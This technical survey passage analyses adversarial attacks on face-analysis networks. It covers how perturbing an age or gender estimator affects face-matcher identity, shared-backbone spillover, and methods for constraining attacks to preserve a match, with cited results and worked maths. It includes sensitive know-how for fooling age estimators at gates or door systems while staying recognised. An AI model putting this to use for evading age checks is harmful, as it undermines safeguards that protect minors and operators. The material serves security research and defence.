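A multi-task network runs the image through its backbone once and passes the resulting features to several small output networks, called heads. Write $B(x)$ for the features. Suppose that the age head computes $w\cdot B(x)$, where $w$ is a vector of weights, and that the identity head computes the embedding $W B(x)$, where $W$ is a matrix. An attack changes the features by $\Delta b = B(x+\delta)-B(x)$. It changes the estimated age and leaves the embedding alone only if

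$$w\cdot\Delta b \ne 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad W\Delta b = 0$$

To leave the embedding unchanged, the identity head has to map the feature change to zero. Whether any nonzero change meets this condition depends on the shapes of the two heads. If the backbone outputs 2,048 features and the identity head reduces them to 512 numbers, at least 1,536 independent directions of feature change have no effect on the embedding. If the identity head turns 512 features into 512 numbers without losing information, every feature change alters the embedding. If the age head takes the embedding as its input, the estimated age can't change unless the embedding does.

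Even where harmless directions exist, an ordinary attack has no reason to choose one. To first order, a pixel change $\delta$ changes the features by $J_B\delta$, where $J_B$ holds the derivative of every feature with respect to every pixel value. The strongest step against the age head within an $L_2$ budget is proportional to $J_B^\top w$, and it changes the embedding in proportion to

$$W J_B J_B^\top w$$

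Even if the two heads rely on entirely different features, so that $Ww=0$, the product above is usually not zero, because the matrix $J_B J_B^\top$ mixes features that respond to the same pixels. For example, the age head might use a feature for wrinkles around the eyes while the identity head uses one for the shape of the eyelids. Both features depend on the same patch of skin, so an attack that changes the first will probably change the second too.

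### Attacks on the shared features

Some attacks exploit the backbone deliberately and ignore the heads. Neural representation distortion pushes the output of a chosen backbone layer, $B_k$, as far as possible from its original value. Dispersion reduction flattens that output by minimising its standard deviation, which removes the contrast that later layers need:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\|B_k(x+\delta)-B_k(x)\|_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\operatorname{std}\big(B_k(x+\delta)\big)$$

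Both methods assume that the early layers of a network learn features that many tasks share. If so, an attacker who damages those features can harm other tasks without knowing their heads or labels.

Zhe and colleagues tested both attacks on a network with a ResNet-18 backbone and five linear heads, each predicting the answer to a yes-or-no question about a celebrity photograph. The perturbation budget was eight brightness levels out of 255. They also ran a cross-task attack, perturbing the image to fool one head and then measuring the accuracy of another. Of the three attacks, this one is closest to an attack on age that damages identity. The last column averages over attacks on each of the other heads.

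| Attribute | Accuracy, no attack | Representation distortion | Dispersion reduction | Attack on another head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 97.7% | 63.5% | 59.3% | 62.8% |
| Wavy hair | 81.2% | 56.5% | 67.3% | 59.2% |
| Lipstick | 93.0% | 60.3% | 48.4% | 51.7% |
| Smiling | 92.1% | 73.8% | 49.2% | 68.3% |
| Black hair | 88.2% | 66.1% | 76.0% | 76.4% |

Attacking a different attribute cut gender accuracy by about 35 percentage points, roughly as much as attacks on the backbone as a whole did. So an attack on one head can severely affect another that shares its backbone. But none of the five heads computed a face embedding, so the experiment doesn't show how large the effect on identity would be.

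The spillover also isn't inevitable. Zhe and colleagues designed an attack that tries to harm only one head. It starts by fine-tuning a copy of the backbone, $B'$, on every task except the target task. The copy gradually loses the features that only the target task needs, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. The attack then searches for a perturbation that makes the original backbone produce the copy's features, or features that go further in the same direction:

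$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\ \big\|B(x+\delta)-\big(B(x)+\beta\,(B'(x)-B(x))\big)\big\|_2 + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{other}}$$

Here $\beta$ sets how far the attack goes, and $\gamma$ weights a penalty for errors by the other heads. With $\beta=20$ and $\gamma=1$, gender accuracy fell to 37.4% while accuracy on the other attributes was 99.8%.

That second figure is far above what those heads achieve on unaltered photographs, so the attack must have moved their inputs considerably, though in a direction that helped. Zhe and colleagues attribute the gain to the fine-tuning, for which the attacker used data that the model's owner had not. The attacker also drew the images for fine-tuning and for the attack from the same labelled tenth of the dataset, and the penalty rewards correct answers. Preserving identity is harder than preserving the answers of four attribute heads, because a yes-or-no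 head stays correct as long as its input remains on the correct side of the decision boundary, while any movement of an embedding counts as identity drift.

### How to measure drift between separate models

When the age estimator and the matcher are separate networks, they share no features, only pixels. One might then try to compare their gradients, since Demontis and colleagues found that gradient alignment helps determine transfer between models that do the same task. This doesn't work for identity drift. Write the squared drift as $D(\delta)=\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|^2$, where $g$ is the matcher's embedding function. Its gradient is

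$$\nabla D(\delta) = 2\,J(x+\delta)^\top\big(g(x+\delta)-g(x)\big)$$

where $J$, the Jacobian, is the matrix of derivatives of the embedding with respect to the pixels. At the unperturbed image the term in brackets is zero, so the gradient is zero for every matcher and every face. It has no angle with the age gradient. Someone who computed the two gradients and found no overlap might conclude that the attack on age is harmless to identity, but the result would be the same for the most entangled pair of models imaginable.

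The Jacobian itself is the right thing to examine. For a small perturbation the embedding moves by about $J\delta$, so the drift is about $\|J\delta\|$. If the matcher scales its embeddings to length 1, this is also roughly the angle of the turn in radians. Write $a=\nabla f(x)$ for the gradient of the estimated age. The strongest step against the age estimator within an $L_2$ budget is $\epsilon a/\|a\|$, which gives

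$$\text{change in age}\approx\epsilon\|a\| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{drift}\approx\epsilon\,\frac{\|Ja\|}{\|a\|}$$

Suppose an image has three pixel values and an embedding has two numbers. The first number rises by 1 per unit of the first pixel value, the second rises by 2 per unit of the second pixel value, and the third pixel value affects neither. The gradient of the predicted age is $(1,2,2)$. A step of length 1 along this gradient adds 3 years to the predicted age and moves the embedding by 1.37. A step of length 1 in the third pixel value alone adds 2 years and doesn't move the embedding. An attacker who wants to keep the embedding fixed therefore loses a third of the effect on age.

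Real images have many more directions of pixel change that leave the embedding unchanged to first order. For a colour image of 112 by 112 pixels and an embedding of 512 numbers, $J$ has 512 rows and 37,632 columns, so at least 37,120 independent directions have this property. An identity constraint blocks the attack to first order only if $a$ lies entirely within the span of the rows of $J$. This happens when the estimator computes age from the embedding, because its gradient is then a combination of those rows. It is very unlikely for separately trained networks. How much an identity constraint weakens the attack depends on how much of $a$ lies within that span, which has to be measured for real age estimators and matchers.

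Like the age gradient, the Jacobian changes as the image changes, so an attack has to keep recomputing which directions are harmless.

An attacked photograph can pass a comparison with the original much more easily than a comparison with another photograph of the same person. For unit-length embeddings, the similarity to the original falls by about $\tfrac12\|J\delta\|^2$, while the similarity to a different photograph can fall in proportion to $\|J\delta\|$. If the attack rotates the embedding by 0.1 radians, its similarity to the original is still 0.995. If the person's passport photograph scored 0.62 before the attack, the same rotation could lower that score to 0.54.

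### Gender attacks tested on face matchers

Rezgui and Bassit (2021), in *Transferability Analysis of an Adversarial Attack on Gender Classification to Face Recognition*, directly tested cross-task transfer between separate networks. They used FGSM to attack a gender classifier, then gave the perturbed photographs to a face recogniser. Both models used the VGG16 architecture but were trained independently. The attack transferred even though it had no access to the recogniser.

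A follow-up, *Transferability analysis of adversarial attacks on gender classification to face recognition* (2022), added networks based on ResNet-50 and a second white-box attack. It compared pairs of photographs whose perturbations were the same size with pairs whose perturbations differed in size. FGSM perturbations transferred when their size was fixed, while those from the second attack did not transfer. Whether an attack on gender also affects identity therefore depends on the method as well as the models. The paper considers the lack of transfer desirable because it would let people hide their gender from a classifier and still be recognised.

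Later, Rezgui, Strisciuglio and Veldhuis, in *Enhancing Soft Biometric Face Template Privacy with Mutual Information-Based Image Attacks*, summarised the 2022 results as showing little effect on face verification. They then measured the damage from a new attack, which aims to make an ArcFace matcher's embeddings less informative about gender. A small network estimates the mutual information between embeddings and gender, which is how much one reveals about the other. The attack takes a single signed step, as in FGSM, to lower this estimate, and nothing in its objective protects identity.

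The effect on gender was measured by training new classifiers on the attacked embeddings. The effect on identity was measured by the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the share of same-person pairs wrongly rejected equals the share of different-person pairs wrongly accepted.

| Photographs | Gender accuracy, before → after | Equal error rate, before → after | Relative rise in matching errors |
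|---|---|---|---|
| LFW (varied conditions) | 85.0% → 75.9% | 0.48% → 0.62% | 28% |
| AgeDB (pairs 30 years apart) | 93.4% → 87.0% | 5.08% → 6.00% | 18% |
| ColorFeret (controlled conditions) | 94.6% → 76.5% | 0.82% → 1.17% | 43% |

The damage is small in absolute terms, less than one percentage point in each case, but the perturbations were also small. Their budgets ranged from 0.00245 to 0.00367, which is less than one brightness level out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. In relative terms, matching errors rose most on the dataset where the attack hid gender best, and least where it hid gender worst. This is what one would expect if gender and identity information overlap, though three datasets are too few to establish a trend.

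I would expect larger budgets to do more harm, though the matching test covered only these small ones.

Two features of the test also make it hard to apply its figures to an airport gate or a bank. Rezgui and colleagues attacked every image in each dataset, so the matcher apparently compared attacked photographs with each other. Two photographs of one person have the same gender label, so the attack may push their embeddings in similar directions and preserve a match that would fail against an unaltered photograph. The test also has no comparison with random noise of the same size, which would separate the effect of attacking gender from that of altering the pixels at all.

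With larger budgets, the newly trained classifiers often predicted gender more accurately from attacked embeddings than from clean ones. Rezgui and colleagues suggest that the classifiers learned to detect the noise the attack added. If that is right, a strong attack on gender moves embeddings a long way without removing the gender information.

### Age and gender as evidence of identity

Developers train face matchers to tell people apart, yet before the attack, simple classifiers could predict gender from the matchers' embeddings with 85% to 95% accuracy (table above). Rezgui and colleagues cite earlier studies that predicted age and ethnicity from such embeddings as well.

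Gender is useful evidence for a matcher because two photographs that differ in gender almost never show the same person. Apparent age is weaker evidence, since people age, but it still helps when most of a person's training photographs come from the same few years. A matcher that has learned to use age will give a lower score to two photographs that differ in apparent age.

Removing an attribute from the embeddings gives some idea of how closely it is tied to identity. Rezgui and colleagues tried Multi-IVE, which suppresses the components most useful for predicting the attribute. On AgeDB it lowered gender accuracy to 87.4%, about the same as their own image attack, but raised the equal error rate from 5.1% to 10.9%. On LFW the rate rose from 0.5% to 2.9%. The components that carried gender evidently carried a lot of identity information too. The image attack achieved similar privacy with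 a much smaller rise in the error rate, so part of that overlap comes from how crudely Multi-IVE removes information.

*Only a Matter of Style* (Alaluf, Patashnik and Cohen-Or, 2021) tested, in two small checks, whether ArcFace could judge how well age-editing software preserves identity. The first used 50 pairs of photographs, each showing one person at two ages. The average cosine similarity was 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The second compared one photograph of a person with photographs of the same person at other ages, and the similarity fell steadily as the age gap grew.

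At the illustrative threshold of 0.30 used earlier, a pair with a similarity of 0.45 still matches. However, its embeddings can turn only another 9.3° before the match might fail, less than half the margin of the earlier pair at 0.62. An attack on age is therefore more likely to break a match when the reference photograph is old, as passport photographs often are.

These were real photographs of people who had aged, so similarity could have fallen because of changes in face shape, weight, hairstyle or camera as well as the cues that an age estimator uses. Alaluf and colleagues concluded that matchers are unreliable for judging identity across large age gaps and recommended asking human viewers instead. Their result doesn't show that a perturbation of a few brightness levels that adds 20 years to an age estimate would reduce similarity as much as 20 years of real ageing. The perturbation might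 exploit patterns in the age estimator that have little to do with how people age.

### Training a matcher to separate age from identity

If matchers confuse age with identity, their developers have a reason to separate the two. Wang, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Decorrelated Adversarial Learning for Age-Invariant Face Recognition*, split the features $x$ that a backbone computes (here $x$ is a feature vector, not an image) into two parts:

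$$x_{\text{age}} = R(x), \qquad x_{\text{id}} = x - R(x)$$

The function $R$ is a small network. Training teaches $x_{\text{id}}$ to identify the person and $x_{\text{age}}$ to predict which of eight age groups the person belongs to. That alone doesn't stop age information from remaining in $x_{\text{id}}$, so a third component looks for what the two parts still have in common. It computes one weighted sum from each part, $v_{\text{id}}=w_{\text{id}}\cdot x_{\text{id}}$ and $v_{\text{age}}=w_{\text{age}}\cdot x_{\text{age}}$, and measures their correlation $\rho$ over a batch of photographs:

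$$\min_{\text{backbone},\,R}\ \ \max_{w_{\text{id}},\,w_{\text{age}}}\ |\rho(v_{\text{id}}, v_{\text{age}})|$$

Training alternates between 20 iterations that update the weights to make the correlation as strong as possible and 50 that update the backbone and $R$ to weaken it. At test time the matcher uses only $x_{\text{id}}$.

Wang and colleagues compared the full method with a matcher trained only on identity and with one that had the age task but no decorrelation. The figures show the share of photographs for which the matcher ranked the right person first, except for CACD-VS, where they show the share of pairs it classified correctly.

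| Test | Identity only | With age task | With age task and decorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FG-NET, among a million other faces | 55.86% | 55.84% | 57.92% |
| MORPH Album 2, 10,000 people | 98.21% | 98.11% | 98.93% |
| CACD-VS, 4,000 pairs | 99.07% | 99.05% | 99.40% |

Adding an age task made almost no difference on these tests, so training a network to predict age doesn't by itself make its identity features independent of age. Decorrelation did help, removing about 40% of the remaining errors on MORPH Album 2, where each person's two photographs have the largest available age gap. These results date from 2019, and current matchers probably handle age gaps better.

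But the problem was far from solved. FG-NET has photographs of people from infancy to age 69, including many children. On FaceScrub, a set of celebrity photographs, the same method identified 77.58% of faces among a million others, about 20 points more than on FG-NET. The two sets probably differ in other ways too, but age is an obvious difference.

There are two reasons to doubt that decorrelation would keep an attack on age from reaching identity. First, zero correlation is weaker than independence. If $v_{\text{age}}$ takes the values $-1$, $0$ and $1$ equally often and $v_{\text{id}}$ is its square, the correlation is zero even though $v_{\text{age}}$ completely determines $v_{\text{id}}$. Second, Wang and colleagues did not test how well a classifier could still predict age from $x_{\text{id}}$.

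The other reason is that the method concerns how features vary across natural photographs, whereas an attacker can create feature changes that no natural photograph would produce. If a perturbation changes the backbone features by $\Delta x$, the identity part changes by

$$\Delta x_{\text{id}} = \Delta x - \big(R(x+\Delta x)-R(x)\big)$$

This is zero only if $R$ absorbs the whole change, which is the shared-backbone condition again. Nothing in training on natural photographs specifically makes $R$ absorb adversarial changes. Decorrelation may still reduce the damage from attacks that imitate real signs of ageing, since those resemble the variation in the training data.

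### Changing identity by perturbing attributes

One attack runs in the opposite direction and changes identity by way of attributes. Jia, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Adv-Attribute*, wanted a matcher to accept one person's photograph as a chosen other person. Instead of perturbing pixels directly, they used StyleGAN, a network that generates realistic faces from a latent vector, a list of numbers that describes the face. Known directions in this latent space add a smile, for example. Their attack adds noise $n_i$ to the direction $z_i$ for each attribute and generates a face from the result:

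$$\hat x = G\Big(m + \sum_i (z_i + n_i)\Big)$$

Here $m$ is the latent vector of the original photograph. The five attributes were smiling, glasses, moustache, blurriness and pale skin. For each attribute, a small network produces the noise, using the difference between the two people's features inside a surrogate matcher. Training rewards similarity to the chosen person and penalises noise that is large or that turns the vector away from the attribute's direction. At each step the method updates only the attribute that would help the attack most.

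The attack was made with two matchers and tested on a third, using 1,000 pairs of people and thresholds that gave a false match rate of 1%. On photographs from the FFHQ dataset, the unseen matcher accepted the altered face as the chosen person in 46.3% of cases when it was IR152, 49.9% when it was MobileFace and 31.9% when it was FaceNet. In the same order, PGD on the pixels reached 19.3%, 21.8% and 2.6%, and the best earlier method designed to produce natural-looking images reached 33.0%, 26.0% and 13.2%. A false match rate of 1% is lenient, and a stricter threshold would lower all of these rates.

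Edits that look like changes of expression or complexion can change a matcher's decision about who someone is, and the effect carries over to matchers that the attacker never used. That fits the idea that matchers share a sensitivity to such features. However, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't strictly confine the adversarial noise to the chosen attribute, so some of the success may come from changes to other parts of the face. They also state that StyleGAN edits of these attributes without the adversarial noise leave identity unchanged.

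The five attributes did not include age or gender, and the attack was meant to change identity. Its success rates are therefore better evidence of how much drift an attacker can cause on purpose than of how much an attack on age causes by accident. In terms of the Jacobian, an identity attack searches for a perturbation that makes $\|J\delta\|$ large in a useful direction, while an attack on age moves along $a$, and the drift it causes depends on $\|Ja\|/\|a\|$.

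## Writing the identity constraint into a gradient attack

A gradient attack on age moves the face's embedding because nothing in its objective discourages this. An attacker with white-box access to a face matcher can penalize this movement, set a hard limit on it, or remove from every step the part that would cause it.

### Penalty, limit and projected step

The penalty is the easiest to add. With an age estimator $f$, a matcher $g$ and a target age $t$, the attacker solves

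$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\ \big(f(x+\delta)-t\big)^2+\lambda\,\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|^2$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between age error and identity drift. PGD can minimise this sum with one extra gradient per step, computed through the matcher. Most of the method can be reused from the face-swapping attack by Lyu and colleagues, which minimises a summed cosine similarity. Subtracting that similarity from the age loss would penalise identity drift instead.

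However, a drift penalty has no effect on the first step of an attack, because the gradient of drift is zero at the unaltered photograph. It limits drift only once the embedding has moved, so it doesn't affect FGSM, which takes a single step. The attacker can avoid this problem by starting from a small random change, or by penalising lost similarity to a second photograph $r$ of the same person, since the gradient of that penalty is normally nonzero from the start.

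A hard limit separates the two goals. The attacker raises the estimated age as far as possible while keeping the drift below a chosen value $\kappa$, or the match score above a threshold $\tau$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon} f(x+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|\le\kappa\quad\text{or}\quad s(x+\delta,\,r)\ge\tau$$

The match-score version is usually the more permissive, and it is closer to what someone at a passport gate needs.

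The third method works on the step itself. If $a$ is the gradient of the estimated age and $J$ holds the derivatives of the embedding, the part of $a$ that leaves the embedding unchanged to first order is

$$a_\perp = a - J^\top(JJ^\top)^{-1}Ja$$

and the attacker steps along $a_\perp$ instead of $a$. (If the rows of $J$ are not independent, a pseudoinverse replaces the inverse.)

A two-pixel example shows how the three differ. The age gradient is $(3,4)$, and matcher A's embedding is a single number with derivative $(1,0)$, so only the first pixel affects it. Without a constraint, the best step of length 1 is $(0.6,0.8)$, which adds 5 years and causes a drift of 0.6. Removing the part of the age gradient along $(1,0)$ leaves $(0,4)$. The unit step in that direction, $(0,1)$, adds 4 years and causes no drift. The steps in the table's penalty rows maximise the age gain minus $\lambda$ times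 the squared drift.

| Constraint | Unit step | Years added | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.60, 0.80) | 5.00 | 0.60 |
| Penalty, $\lambda=3.3$ | (0.28, 0.96) | 4.68 | 0.28 |
| Penalty, $\lambda=13$ | (0.10, 0.995) | 4.28 | 0.10 |
| Drift limit, $\kappa=0.28$ | (0.28, 0.96) | 4.68 | 0.28 |
| Projected step | (0, 1) | 4.00 | 0 |

Cutting the drift by more than half reduces the age gain by only 6%, while eliminating the drift reduces the gain by 20%. An attacker who only needs the photograph to match should therefore allow some drift.

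With the right weight, the penalty gives the same step as the limit, but the right weight differs from face to face. If a second photograph had the age gradient $(6,8)$, making the estimator twice as sensitive to changes in it, the weight of 3.3 would allow a drift of 0.39 instead of 0.28. An attacker who tunes $\lambda$ on a few photographs and then applies it to thousands will therefore lose the identity match on some and get less age change than the limit allows on others. A squared penalty also never brings the drift in this example to zero, whatever the weight, because the penalty on a very small drift is smaller than the resulting gain in age change.

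A hard limit means the same thing across faces but is harder to enforce. PGD can clip pixel values to the budget because the budget is a box or ball, but the set of images with acceptable drift has no such simple shape. The attacker can instead shrink a perturbation until it passes the check, or adjust $\lambda$ while the attack runs. If the original photograph matches the reference, a solution always exists, since a perturbation of zero passes.

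The projected step needs no weight, but it takes more computation. Computing $J$ for a 512-number embedding normally takes 512 backward passes through the matcher, compared with one for the penalty. An attacker who only wants to preserve the score against $r$ can project out only that score's gradient, which takes a single extra pass.

The other problem arises under an $L_\infty$ budget, where FGSM and PGD keep only the sign of each gradient entry. Suppose the matcher's derivative is $(1,2)$ and the age gradient is still $(3,4)$. The projection gives $(0.8,-0.4)$, which raises the estimated age without changing the embedding. Taking signs gives $(1,-1)$, a step that changes the embedding by 1 and lowers the estimated age by a year. Rescaling the projected gradient to $(1,-0.5)$ instead keeps the drift at zero and adds one year. Like taking signs, clipping pixels to the valid range can reintroduce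 drift. Even without these effects, the projection is exact only for infinitesimal steps, so the attacker still has to measure drift during the attack.

### Anonymising chosen attributes

Chhabra, Singh and colleagues used the penalty form to protect privacy in *Anonymizing k-Facial Attributes via Adversarial Perturbations* (2018). They wanted to let people submit a photograph to a driving-licence database, for example, without letting anyone use it for more than identity matching. Earlier attacks on single attributes had also affected other attributes. In work they cite by Rozsa and colleagues, flipping a classifier's answer on lipstick also flipped its answers on heavy makeup and attractiveness.

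The user chooses which attributes to suppress and which to preserve. For each attribute $U$ the attack sets a target class $j$, which is a wrong class if the user wants to suppress the attribute and the original class if the user wants to preserve it. With $T$ for the altered image and $P$ for the classifier's score, the attribute loss is

$$F(T)=\sum_U \max\Big(-c,\ \max_{k\ne j}P(U_k\mid T)-P(U_j\mid T)\Big)$$

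Each term falls until the target class leads the next-best class by the margin $c$. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a score of 0.9 for male and 0.1 for female, the target is female and $c$ is 0.1. The term starts at 0.8 and reaches its floor of $-0.1$ when the scores are 0.45 and 0.55. Changing the image further for this attribute would not lower the term. This floor reduces unnecessary damage, because pushing for more confidence would use up pixel changes and probably cause more drift.

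To preserve identity as well, Chhabra and colleagues add a distance between the original and altered faces' embeddings:

$$\min_T\ F(T)+\|I-T\|_2^2+D\big(\mathrm{Id}_I,\mathrm{Id}_T\big)$$

Here $I$ is the original image and $D$ is the Euclidean distance. The method penalises the size of the change instead of setting a fixed perturbation budget. A tanh function keeps pixel values in the valid range. The formula gives the three terms equal weight, so their balance depends on the relative scales of the classifier scores, the squared pixel changes summed over the whole image, and the embedding distances. The optimiser runs for 10,000 iterations.

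The attack targeted gender, smiling and attractiveness together on the 19,962 test photographs of the CelebA celebrity dataset, and the classifier got these attributes wrong almost every time. The share of men it labelled as male fell from 87.7% to 3.9%, and it labelled every woman as male. For smiling and attractiveness, its accuracy fell below 0.5%, both on faces with the attribute and on faces without it. In another test, the attack flipped the same three attributes while preserving the score distributions for heavy makeup and high cheekbones.

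On MUCT, a set of webcam photographs of 276 people, the gender classifier was wrong about all 3,706 photographs after the attack. An earlier method that blended each face with another person's face caused errors on 77% of its photographs. But flipping an attribute gives little protection against someone who knows the photographs were altered, because if the classifier is always wrong, they can recover the gender by reversing its answer.

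The attack's identity term used OpenFace as its matcher. Chhabra and colleagues then tested recognition with OpenFace and with VGGFace, which that term did not use. They compared unaltered photographs with gender-altered ones, on MUCT and on 6,000 pairs from LFWcrop, a set of cropped news photographs. This is a better test than comparing each altered photograph with its own original. They report the results as curves and describe the effect on recognition as minimal, but do not state a match rate at a fixed false match rate. The LFWcrop curves show false match rates from 0 to 1 on a linear scale, so a rate of 0.01%, which a security application might require, falls at the extreme left edge, where a large loss of matches would be hard to see.

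The identity test covered gender but not age. The matchers date from 2015 and 2016, so the result is mainly of historical interest. It showed that an attack on the models of that time could include an identity term and still completely reverse one attribute.

Researchers working on multi-label classifiers, which assign several labels to one image, formulated the same problem at about this time. *Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) defines a targeted attack by one set of labels to change and another to hold fixed. *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency* (2022) compares an attack that aims only to change the first set with one that adds a term to hold the second set fixed. The added term protects the other labels but leaves the attacker fewer perturbations to choose from, as in the two-pixel example.

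### Hiding gender with no identity term

The mutual-information attack that Rezgui and colleagues published in 2024 addresses the informed observer, who may train a new gender classifier on the altered embeddings. Its single signed step lowers $\hat I$, the estimate of how much the embeddings reveal about gender:

$$x^*=x-\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \hat I(g(X);Y)\big)$$

The estimate comes from a small network $q$ that predicts gender from the embedding. For $N$ photographs it is

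$$\hat I=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big[\log q(y_i\mid g(x_i))-\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N\log q(y_j\mid g(x_i))\Big]$$

The first term is high when $q$ assigns a high probability to the person's own gender. The second term averages over everyone's gender labels, so the difference measures how much better the embedding fits the person's own label than a randomly drawn one.

With only two classes this simplifies. If a share $p$ of the photographs have the same gender label as photograph $i$, and $q_i$ is the probability that $q$ gives to that label, the expression in square brackets equals

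$$(1-p)\,\log\frac{q_i}{1-q_i}$$

An ordinary FGSM attack on $q$ follows the gradient of the same log-odds, scaled by a different positive factor. The sign function removes that factor, so the two attacks take the same step unless a very confident prediction makes one gradient round to zero. The mutual-information attack on gender is therefore effectively FGSM against the estimator's own gender predictor.

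The expression also keeps decreasing as $q_i$ falls past 0.5, where the predictor would be guessing. With equal numbers of men and women, it is about 1.1 at $q_i=0.9$, zero at 0.5 and about $-1.1$ at 0.1. Gradient descent on it therefore pushes embeddings past 0.5 towards the wrong gender. A large step can make the two groups separable again, which helps explain why the budget has to be so small for the attack to hide gender from newly trained classifiers.

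On 5,000 LFW photographs, newly trained classifiers reached 75% accuracy after the mutual-information attack and 82% after FGSM against a separate gender classifier. On ColorFeret they reached 75% and 79%, and on AgeDB the gap was small. Given the equivalence above, the advantage probably comes from which network the attack used rather than from the information-theoretic objective. The researchers also trained a separate estimator on each dataset, so the attack might do less well on faces from a new source.

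The formula has no identity term, so the tiny perturbation budget acted as the identity constraint. The study reports equal error rates but not the true match rate at a fixed false match rate, so the loss in matching accuracy could be larger at a strict threshold.

On AgeDB, Rezgui and colleagues also tried a budget of 0.3, which makes the noise plainly visible. Newly trained classifiers recovered gender with 89.0% accuracy from attacked embeddings alone, but with only 83.3% accuracy when half the embeddings came from unaltered photographs.

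Later work has also protected the embedding directly instead of altering the photograph. *Shielding Latent Face Representations From Privacy Attacks* (2025) tested several protections against classifiers for gender, age and ethnicity. Compression, differential privacy and template protection all leaked substantial information about these attributes, while encrypting the embeddings prevented the leakage with little loss in recognition. Encryption is an option for the operator of a matcher, but not for someone who controls only the photograph.

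### Adjusting the weights while the attack runs

The difficulty of choosing a penalty weight has a partial solution in Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stealthy Multi-task Adversarial Attacks*, a paper they have since revised. Their method, called SMTA², attacks one output of a multi-task network and requires that no other task's loss increase:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon} L_{\text{tgt}}(x+\delta,y_{\text{tgt}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_i(x+\delta,y_i)\le L_i(x,y_i)\ \text{ for every other task } i$$

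To make this solvable by gradient steps, they replace it with a weighted sum $\sum_i w_iL_i(x+\delta,y_i)$, which the attack maximises. The attacked task gets a positive weight and the others start with negative ones. In the manual version, the attacker runs the whole attack, checks which tasks got worse, strengthens their weights and tries again. The automatic version updates the weights after every gradient step:

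$$w_i\leftarrow w_i-\eta_i\big(L_i(x+\delta,y_i)-L_i(x,y_i)\big)$$

Suppose a protected task has a loss of 0.40 on the original image, its weight is $-1$ and $\eta_i$ is 0.5. If a step raises the loss to 0.60, the weight becomes $-1.10$, and the next step protects the task more strongly. If the loss then falls to 0.36, the weight moves back to $-1.08$. Whenever the task meets its constraint, the method also multiplies $\eta_i$ by a factor below 1 so that the weight settles. Updating the weights adds almost no computation to the attack, because it takes far less than computing a gradient.

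The algorithm shrinks $\eta_i$ but has no rule for enlarging it again, so it responds slowly if a task breaks its constraint late in the attack. Guo and colleagues also state that suitable weights guarantee an optimal solution of the constrained problem. That holds for convex problems under mild conditions, but neural network losses are not convex, and a weighted sum can then miss the best constrained solution whatever its weights. The experiments therefore support the method better than the guarantee does.

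The first set of experiments used NYUv2, a collection of indoor scenes. The network labels the object each pixel belongs to (segmentation) and estimates depth and the direction each surface faces. The table gives the results for PGD with a budget of 8/255 and automatic weights. Higher segmentation scores and lower errors are better.

| Attacked task | Other tasks protected? | Segmentation score | Depth error | Surface-direction error |
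|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.56 | 40.57 | 23.41 |
| Segmentation | No | 10.11 | 78.36 | 36.23 |
| Segmentation | Yes | 12.32 | 39.56 | 23.21 |
| Depth | No | 14.58 | 240.52 | 41.16 |
| Depth | Yes | 52.83 | 225.11 | 22.36 |
| Surface direction | No | 18.91 | 93.36 | 68.05 |
| Surface direction | Yes | 46.93 | 38.03 | 63.29 |

An unconstrained attack on segmentation nearly doubled the depth error. Adding the constraint brought the depth error slightly below its level on unaltered images, and the attack still did 94% as much damage to segmentation. Constrained attacks on depth and surface direction kept 92% and 89% of their effect. The constraint barely weakened the attacks at half the budget, while under an $L_2$ budget of 10 they kept between 77% and 87% of their effect.

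These percentages may overstate how well the method works, because the unconstrained attacks were not as strong as they could have been. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, the constrained attack on disparity (a measure related to depth) produced an error of 1,008, compared with 825 for the unconstrained attack. The unconstrained attacker may use any perturbation that the constrained one can, so its search must have stopped short of the optimum. The constraint probably weakens the attack more than the comparison suggests.

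The constraint also held on adversarially trained networks. On Cityscapes at the same budget, the protected attack lowered the segmentation score from 54.20 to 28.69, whereas on the undefended network the score fell to 10.02. Results on the other two tasks were equal to or slightly better than their baselines. However, the paper lists identical clean scores for the defended and undefended networks, and adversarial training normally changes those scores, so the baselines may not be the defended network's own.

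None of these tasks involves faces, and the constraint would need changing before it could protect identity. Identity drift is zero at the original photograph, so forbidding any increase would forbid all drift. The attacker would have to allow a tolerance $\kappa$ or require a minimum similarity to another photograph. The protected tasks in the experiments also had correct answers that the attack could use, which explains how the segmentation score could rise from 46.56 to 52.83 during an attack on depth. Someone attacking a new photograph would often have only the network's own outputs to preserve.

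The results are averages over a dataset, which can hide failures on individual images. If nine images have a depth error of 35 and a tenth has an error of 80, double its clean value, the average is 39.5, which is still below the clean average of 40.57. For a face matcher, the tenth image would be a person it no longer recognises. Guo and colleagues also tested each perturbation only on the network they used to make it, so the results don't show whether the protection would transfer to another network.

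Guo and colleagues consider an attack that leaves other tasks intact to be harder to notice, but that depends on whether anyone compares the tasks' outputs. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) detects attacks by checking whether two tasks' outputs disagree. Attacks on one task left the other relatively unaffected, which made them easier to detect. The paper also tests an adaptive attacker who adds a term for consistency between the outputs. A high weight on that term can weaken the attack, while a low weight can leave the outputs inconsistent.

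A face system could run a similar check if it knew its users' ages. Suppose a matcher recognises an account holder whose recorded age is 16, but the age estimator returns 27. Because the attack left the identity match intact, the system can compare the two ages and detect the attack. A service that estimates age without identifying the person has no recorded age to compare with the estimate.

### Attacking an output the attacker can't see

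SMTA² needs the loss of the task it attacks, which a visitor can't compute for a door system's hidden age estimator. The catastrophic-forgetting attack described earlier doesn't need that loss. Zhe and colleagues assume that the attacker has the network's backbone, access to the visible tasks, and labelled data for those tasks. Having the backbone is realistic when a developer has used a public pretrained model unchanged.

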